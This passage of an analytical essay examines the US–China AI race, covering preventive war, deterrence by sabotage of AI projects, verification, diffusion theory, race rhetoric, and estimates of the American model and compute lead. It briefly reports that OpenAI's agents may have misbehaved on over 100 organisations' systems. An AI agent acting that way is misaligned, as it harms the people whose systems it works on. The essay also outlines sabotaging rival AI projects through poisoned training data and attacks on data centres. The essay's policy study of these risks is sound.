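The payoff of 5 requires both sides to hold back, but a government controls only its own choice. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objected to a one-sided halt on these grounds, saying it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic because each side's behaviour affects the other's. If the United States races, Chinese leaders have more reason to think they must race to avoid being dominated, and less reason to think an agreement is possible. The belief that a race is inevitable could therefore help cause one.

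This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. AI seems to produce an especially bad one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count aircraft and missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI capability. Two governments may look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead, or both may conclude they would win a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, but worry that American talk of a race will persuade it to start.

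However, the United States can influence but not control whether China races. If the United States held back, China might race anyway, for its own reasons. The United States would then have used up some of its lead to learn this, and whether it could do so safely would depend on how long the lead was.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in provoking a race. One is that the United States might be overtaken, since at most one country can win and developers who ignore safety may move fastest. This is their weakest point, because a country that holds back while its rival races is even more likely to be overtaken, so the danger counts against racing only if there would otherwise be no race.

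Racing would also increase the danger of war by speeding up the automation of armed forces and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. An AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The last danger, losing control of AI, has no counterpart in earlier arms races, and it would also harm countries that stayed out of the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares it with a fear in the Manhattan Project that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and calculations put the actual risk below that. The paper suggests that officials in an AI race might accept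 a risk of ten per cent or more if the alternative was to fall behind.

Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States room to deal with this danger. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed a great deal. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm it with acceptable losses. The United States would also have to want such a regime. They see little sign that Trump's administration does, though the White House accord that Amodei welcomed in November suggests somewhat more interest than they allowed for.

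### Preventive war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the advocates' own premises to argue against racing. They say racing makes sense only on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, since otherwise there is little reason to rush. The second is that governments are rational, understand this advantage and care above all about survival. If rival governments don't understand what is at stake, they are not racing for superintelligence.

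But a rational government that believed this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and none is attractive. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres, power use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might see no need to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

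Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the American lead does not last, but if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

A country that got through all this would still have to control what it had built. To outmatch every other army and AI project, a system would have to improve extremely fast, and the faster a system improves, the harder it is to control. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

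The argument is good against people who expect a decisive advantage, but much weaker against those who want to lead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Its prediction of war also depends on governments acting on a theory about a technology that does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues suspect that most leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

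The historical precedents for preventive attack are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack and accepted both rivals' bombs. But it could expect to keep its own deterrent, and a state facing a rival's superintelligence might not.

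This danger comes more from the size of the lead, and from what rivals think the leader will do with it, than from haste. A leader that moved slowly and carefully towards overwhelming superiority could still frighten China into attacking. The argument therefore applies to the lead Anthropic hopes for as well as to development at full speed, at least if that lead would let democracies dominate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

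Hendrycks, Schmidt (the former chair of the NSCAI) and Wang argue that no great power will let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, and they argue that this threat of attack could keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

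A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult, because burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still sabotage it.

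Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the Manhattan Project for AGI that the congressional commission recommended. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would respond before the project finished. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They say they are describing a situation the great powers are already in, not calling for attacks. They would eventually allow superintelligence to be developed slowly under joint supervision, with the benefits shared.

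Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects, but are unsure that governments should try it. Progress in algorithms and chips doesn't depend on any one site, so sabotage would delay it without stopping it. If companies got much better at resisting hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside one data centre could start a nuclear war. Deterrence also fails if a government doesn't think its rivals are willing to attack.

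*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another response to MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. But restraint and assurance require each side to have some idea of what the other is doing. MAIM requires this too, unless it relies on spies.

### Leading without racing

None of these critics says that the United States should stop competing. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American policy of keeping a general technological advantage, which they think need not involve one. Hendrycks and colleagues want more American chip factories, secure supplies of drones, easier immigration for AI scientists and faster military adoption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of the research organisation RAND propose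 that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. It could, for example, prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

Leading is harder to distinguish from racing for Chinese officials than for American ones, because Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether export controls are meant to preserve an ordinary advantage or to prepare for domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list slowing competitors as one of the two priorities of a country that races. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes tighter enforcement against smuggling advanced chips into China. The United States would therefore need some way to show China that it was leading without racing.

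### Checking that the other side holds back

Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They start from research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that its security is endangered. This is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not yet integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

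AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would pass, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and because nobody yet depends on superintelligence. They also think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those payoffs, a side should cooperate if the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. With the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, the threshold is one in three. How good the inspections must be therefore depends heavily on how much better cooperation is than racing, and governments may disagree about that.

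The line between a superintelligence project and ordinary AI has also become harder to draw. By 2026, companies were selling the public the same models that were helping to build their successors. An inspector would have to know what a data centre was computing, not just how big it was. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day check this and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets, but they call the idea speculative. Even good inspections might not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

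Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to keep a major power from racing, and they offer severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

Some cooperation needs no inspections. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Soviet accidents would have endangered Americans too. A country that found a way to align advanced AI would have the same reason to share it. The comparison is inexact because a method that makes AI do what its developers intend also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a permissive action link does not make a warhead a better weapon.

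## The case that the AI race is misdescribed

Opponents of racing mostly accept that the United States and China are competing, or soon could be, to build the most powerful AI. Other critics dispute this description. Some argue that a country gains power by using AI across its economy and armed forces, so having the best model for a few months matters little. Others argue that the idea of a race has spread because it benefits the companies and officials who promote it. Neither objection depends on believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

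### How earlier technologies shifted power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for the first objection in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against the leading-sectors theory. According to a review for the IMF (2024), this theory holds that the first country to adopt a disruptive technology in key industries rises to global economic dominance, as Britain supposedly did through textiles and iron. A government that believes this will try to get ahead in a few new, fast-growing industries and keep rivals out of them.

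Ding's alternative concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which many industries can use. His article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* explains how they make a country more powerful. At first the invention does little for growth, because few firms know how to use it. The country then has to adapt its institutions so that far more people learn the relevant engineering skills. As the technology spreads from one industry to the next, a process Ding calls diffusion, productivity rises across the whole economy. The country that manages diffusion best pulls ahead, even if another country invented the technology.

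Ding's clearest example is how the United States overtook Britain, which begins with a British invention. In the late 1700s, Cort's puddling process made wrought iron cheap and plentiful. Ding says in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal* that iron goods were not a large share of British exports and did not earn large monopoly profits. The process did not have much effect on growth until about 1815, after cheap iron had led to precision machining and many industries were using iron machinery.

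Better machine tools later let manufacturers cut wood and metal so exactly that every copy of a part was the same, so workers could assemble products without filing each part to fit. Between 1870 and 1914 American manufacturers spread this method through many industries, and the United States took over economic leadership from Britain. Yet the United States was "very far from the scientific research frontier" at the time, Ding told The Wire China. Britain and Germany were ahead in chemicals, the kind of new, science-based industry that the leading-sectors theory treats as decisive.

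Ding also cites Japan as a challenger that failed to overtake the United States. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

Ding has only three cases, and he is careful about what he concludes from them. In a podcast for the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that his book was not an attempt to explain everything that made Britain a great power, only how technology contributed, if technology drove Britain's rise. His theory is also about economic leadership, which changes hands over decades. It is little help in judging whether one country could break into another's power grid within months, the sort of threat that worries Anthropic.

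A more basic difficulty in applying Ding's history to AI is that AI may be able to do AI research and teach businesses how to adopt it, whereas iron machinery could do neither for itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts partly by whether they expect AI to differ in this way. Some expect recursive self-improvement to make even a small lead permanent. If they are right, the contest could be over before diffusion has had time to matter. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the existing economic and military order, and for them Ding's history is a good guide. Much of the disagreement about models and diffusion therefore depends on how powerful people expect AI to become.

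### Putting AI to use

The best-known application of Ding's idea to the current AI race is Klaassen and McDonald's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They argue that for most industries a model close to the best is good enough if firms build it deeply into their work. They think China may be years ahead in doing this. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. DeepSeek's models are used in 260 Chinese hospitals. By their figures, only 40 per cent of American and European firms have integrated AI into their work.

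These numbers are weaker support for the argument than they seem. Much of the automation in factories and ports doesn't depend on frontier models, so it is weak evidence about who will make better use of them. Klaassen and McDonald also give no figure for Chinese firms to compare with the 40 per cent. The Western figure itself depends on what counts as adoption. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites a McKinsey estimate that about 78 per cent of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose.

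In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 EIG podcast interview, Ding called China a fast follower and described the belief that it is poised to overtake the United States in AI as an illusion. Someone can accept his theory and still think that the United States is ahead in diffusion.

Klaassen and McDonald also argue that people who distrust a technology resist it at work and in politics. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. In their view, Western governments should therefore want independent testing, open rules and help for displaced workers, because these would speed up adoption. By their own account, though, China adopted AI quickly with much weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties, and its people trust AI because digital technology has visibly improved their lives for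 decades. China's example therefore does not show that such measures speed up adoption. Their claim is about democracies, where a distrustful public can block what it dislikes, but they give no example of a democracy where stricter safety rules led to faster adoption.

They also keep the idea of a race and change only what it is about. They write, "The race is not to deploy fastest, but to deploy best". A Chinese lead in adoption might alarm Washington as much as a Chinese lead in models.

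### A lead in what, by how much, for how long?

Which country seems to be ahead in AI depends heavily on which race is being measured. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

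When Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown no longer than the American lead, Bauschard asked what the United States was supposed to be leading in. He listed twelve possibilities, including cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, technical education and the ability to fit AI into institutions. In one of his examples, the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, schools and hospitals.

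Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that officials learn almost nothing from "China might lead" until somebody says what China could then do that it cannot do now. He wants to know whether an advantage is offensive or defensive, works outside a benchmark, and is large enough to overcome the other side's countermeasures. He also asks whether a country can deploy it at scale, whether it will outlast the next model release, and whether it affects one sector or the whole economy and army. A Chinese system would pass this test if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, but a higher place on a leaderboard would not be enough.

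The questions are fair, and they weaken some of the claims for a lead more than others. Anthropic's example of Mythos Preview and the Firefox repairs holds up quite well because it shows a specific ability being used outside a benchmark. Amodei's fear of Chinese AI-driven drones holds up less well because he does not say how large a lead in models China would need or how long it would take to turn that lead into drones.

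Anthropic's paper *2028* had already answered part of the objection by counting adoption and distribution among its four fronts and denying that there is a finish line. American policy has also turned towards adoption since 2025. The objection therefore applies best to the congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Anthropic still measures the lead it wants by model capability. None of its main requests to the government would speed up adoption at home, whereas a follower of Ding would probably put training engineers first.

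### How companies have used the race

The second objection concerns the people who tell the story of an AI race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the fullest history of that story. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about technology companies as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". Hashim edits Transformer, so the article and the paper are not independent evidence.

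The story of an AI race with China took hold in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying in the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

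Defence suppliers had a more specific commercial interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both Scale AI and Palantir won large contracts. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China, and in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was himself urging technology companies to help.

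The evidence that race thinking changed policy is strongest for the chip export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022. The NSCAI had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment the year before, and some of the people behind that kind of thinking later worked in government. Transformer cites a *Wired* report that traced the controls to a few officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic. These officials had links to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. In January 2025, Biden's senior advisers told reporters that they had made every move on AI in order to beat China.

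This is good evidence that officials believed in a race and acted on that belief. It is much weaker evidence that companies persuaded them of it, because the controls reduced American chipmakers' sales and much of the influence came from research groups. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of those groups and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

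Under President Trump, officials kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. Several of his advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Biden's officials had used the race as a reason to keep chips from China, but Sacks used it as a reason to sell them. He also said DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI. But DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so it could at most justify the decision after the fact.

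Companies used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but Transformer offers no evidence that fear of China persuaded him. In its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Trump's plan then gave the industry much of what it wanted. Several officials responsible for AI policy had worked at or invested in companies that stood to gain, so it is hard to tell whether the rhetoric persuaded them or they already agreed.

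To study how such arguments reached legislators, Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Speakers dismissed some ways of governing AI as unworkable and others as anti-American. The study cannot show whether senators would have acted differently had they heard other testimony.

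### Whether the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. Whether he is right depends on what Chinese leaders want.

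He thinks it plausible, as proponents of a lead warn, that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He worries that some people in a government will be trying to reach superintelligence first while their colleagues think they are competing over an ordinary, if important, technology. Both groups may support the same policies for different reasons. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would have worked if officials within each country had disagreed so much about what the bombs could do.

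Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) makes the charge more firmly, calling the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". It argues that AI innovations spread so quickly that an American lead matters little, and that differences of language and culture would keep the United States and its allies from simply switching to Chinese suppliers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the fiction could become self-fulfilling. A collection of essays from Cambridge University's AI and Geopolitics Project makes a similar point, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. There is little direct evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening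 line, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how American rhetoric could affect Chinese policy.

### Rules that might themselves improve security

Even if the race is real, fear of losing it may lead a country to make itself less safe. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether deregulation delivers the security its supporters promise, leaving aside whether "arms race" is a good description. He calls their belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true: a lead won by moving fast lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed improves security more than the missing rules would have.

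Abiri disputes the first by citing Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He disputes the second largely by analogy with environmental regulation. A review of the evidence found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. AI companies may be different, since a delay of a few months matters more to them than to a maker of cars or cement.

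His most important argument is against the third. He argues that a country without rules on liability or on labelling AI-made content is more exposed to machine-made propaganda and cyberattacks. If orders for synthetic DNA aren't screened and models aren't tested for dangerous biological abilities, more people can get help making a biological weapon. And if developers are racing towards AGI, removing oversight takes away the means of keeping it under human control.

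The DNA example is the most persuasive, because a laboratory that checks its orders protects people no matter which country's model helped the customer. Requiring labels on AI content would do less against foreign propagandists, who would ignore the rule. Requiring tests of American models would do nothing about a dangerous open-weight model from China, although it could still prevent an American model from causing the same harm first.

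Proponents of deregulation can also cite the shrinking gap in their favor. If the United States is only a few months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by a few months would eliminate its lead. Abiri's point about fast copying partly answers this, since Americans could learn from Chinese developers just as quickly if China took the lead. But that answer fails if recursive self-improvement makes a lead permanent.

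Abiri's evidence that race rhetoric has changed policy is mixed. Trump's White House explicitly justified revoking Biden's order by saying that its requirements would threaten American technological leadership. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, where regulators in 2023 dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. He acknowledges that the evidence on China is circumstantial because officials there deliberate in private.

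Race talk has not blocked every safeguard, either. Even the Action Plan called for government tests of models and for screening of DNA orders. American politicians have also cited the race to argue for regulation. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, launched his plan for regulating AI with a speech warning that China could leap ahead and set the rules for the technology.

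### What the motives show

This history does not settle whether the United States needs a lead. Companies would have reason to talk about China whether or not China was dangerous, so their profiting from the claim is not evidence that it is false. Karpf says that all of Amodei's proposals for pacing benefit Anthropic, but he still thinks Amodei believes what he writes.

A speaker's motive matters more when outsiders cannot check the claim. Altman's story of a secret Chinese project in 2017 rested largely on his word, and he was asking for money at the time. The Firefox repairs, by contrast, are evidence that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws, even though Anthropic benefits from people knowing this.

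The companies also disagree about what the race requires, most clearly on chip exports. Nvidia and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have opposed the stricter export controls that Anthropic wants. This counts against the idea that the industry invented the race to get a shared set of policies. It also means that an official who wants to beat China cannot tell from that goal alone whether to sell it chips.

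## How large the American lead is and what slowing down would cost

A government that plans to give up part of its lead to work on safety has to know how large that lead is. Estimates of the American lead in models range from about two months to about ten, while the United States has roughly nine times as much compute as China. These measures can both be right, and whether the country can slow down and still stay ahead depends a great deal on which one matters more.

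### Models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, because it keeps a common scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score around 1 September. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

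A lag measured in time grows every day and drops when a new model appears, so an average is more useful than a snapshot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index is 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

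Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method and estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It relies on data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a person would need. Closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

All of these estimates compare open models with closed ones. This is a fairly good proxy for comparing China with America because the best open models are Chinese, but it can overstate or understate the American lead. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary, which would make the true lead smaller than estimated. The lead could also be larger than estimated, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private.

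A bigger worry is that tests with public questions may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the nine with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not. If so, the real gap may be nearly twice as long as the shorter figures. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* for the Hoover Institution, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

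It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But on Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. No estimate comes near the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

### Compute

The gap in chip production is far wider. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which Anthropic cites, projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, as well as those from Huawei's Chinese competitors.

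Estimates of the compute each country actually has are less lopsided. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of just over six to one. Wang's figure for November 2026 is about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one. Anthropic cites a study that projects about eleven to one if Washington tightens its restrictions.

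These ratios are much lower than the one for production because Chinese companies use American chips as well as Huawei's, some bought legally, some smuggled in and some rented abroad. The nine-to-one ratio therefore depends partly on policy, and would be higher if China had only its own chips.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. But it calls this lead fragile, because limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are holding back construction in the United States while China and the Gulf states try to attract or build more clusters.

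According to RAND, China can be only a few months behind with a ninth of America's compute because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with much less can concentrate what it has and still produce one very good model, but it can't run that model for as many users, try as many research ideas at once or support as many rival developers. On this view, comparing the best Chinese and American models on benchmarks misses most of what compute is good for.

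### Adoption

Adoption has no common unit, so nobody can state the lead in months or multiples. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as concentrated on the frontier and the Chinese one as increasingly about deployment, but these strategies don't show how much either country has achieved. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) presents the survey's results as a sign of Chinese strength in robotics and manufacturing. The results fit Klaassen and McDonald's figures on robots and ports but, like those figures, are weak evidence about frontier models.

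American developers seem to be ahead among businesses that buy general-purpose models. Anthropic says companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier models. But open models have an advantage on price. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on an Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 per cent as much.

A country can also lead in compute without leading in adoption, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. The owner of a data centre abroad can use American chips to offer customers a Chinese model.

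### How the lead leaks

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which reaches China by several routes.

Smuggling is one way Chinese companies get advanced American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing these chips to China. According to American officials and press reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China.

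Renting restricted chips is easier, and it is often legal because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

Chinese laboratories can collect data for distillation without any restricted chips in China, by opening thousands of accounts with American developers under false identities. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories do this to avoid building their own data. Among American contributions to Chinese AI, tilmanr and Schaeffer think this one deserves particular attention, because it plausibly matters a lot and companies and officials could do something about it. But a laboratory still needs a fair amount of compute to distil well. It can also copy only what a model it has access to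 already does, so distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but can't by itself put it ahead.

Theft of weights would be worse, since the thief gets the whole model, even if its developer has never released it. Parrack, citing earlier work by RAND, writes that the leading laboratories are not on course to withstand a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that in July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. The break-in fell short of stealing a frontier model, but a state could devote far more people and time to an attack than a start-up can.

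The last route is open release by American companies. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. These releases probably give Chinese developers little for now, because by Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model is three months behind the best Chinese one.

### Whether export controls work

The most persuasive evidence for the controls comes from executives at leading Chinese laboratories, who name compute as a chief constraint and the controls as the reason. One, at a Chinese cloud company, described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". He also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. Anthropic adds that Beijing was already investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls, so they can't have caused that effort, although they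 may well have made it more urgent.

Critics can point out that four years after the chip controls began, the best Chinese systems are still only months behind. Anthropic blames leaks in the controls. It may be right, but this explanation makes the policy hard to test, because supporters could cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and still attribute a narrow one to leaks.

A fairer test is the July 2025 prediction by CNAS (2025) that the capability gap would widen as the controls took hold, if technical trends continued. Epoch AI's average gap has since grown from three months to four, a small change in the predicted direction, but Raschka's figures for R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro show the gap narrowing.

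Chinese engineers have also learnt to get more from each chip. Chan described their work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Moonshot built its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to run at low precision from the start. But very low precision can make a model worse, and American companies use the same methods, so quantization stretches China's supply of chips without closing the gap.

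The controls have clearly limited how much compute China has, but their effect on the quality of its best models is much less certain. They are therefore easier to justify as a way to limit how many AI systems China can run than as a way to keep its best models behind America's.

American export controls on chips are still unsettled. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend them from sales to remote access, but by May the bill had not passed the Senate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as standing between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them vigorously, and considers something in between more likely. The paper followed a month of leaks, scandal and infighting over the controls, some of it involving Jensen Huang, whom the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute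 and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) already calls Nvidia's former chief executive.

### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only its effect on American security. In his version of pacing, companies might cap the compute used for frontier research but would continue to deploy AI. He concludes that the United States can do this without undermining its security, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a lead of a few months in research.

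Parrack first argues that haste causes setbacks too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might take no longer overall. This assumes that haste caused the setbacks, which is plausible, but his list of incidents doesn't establish it.

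The second argument is about research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but not all research can be done in parallel, so he estimates that the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If returns diminished faster and the cube root were more accurate, its research would be about 1.5 times as fast.

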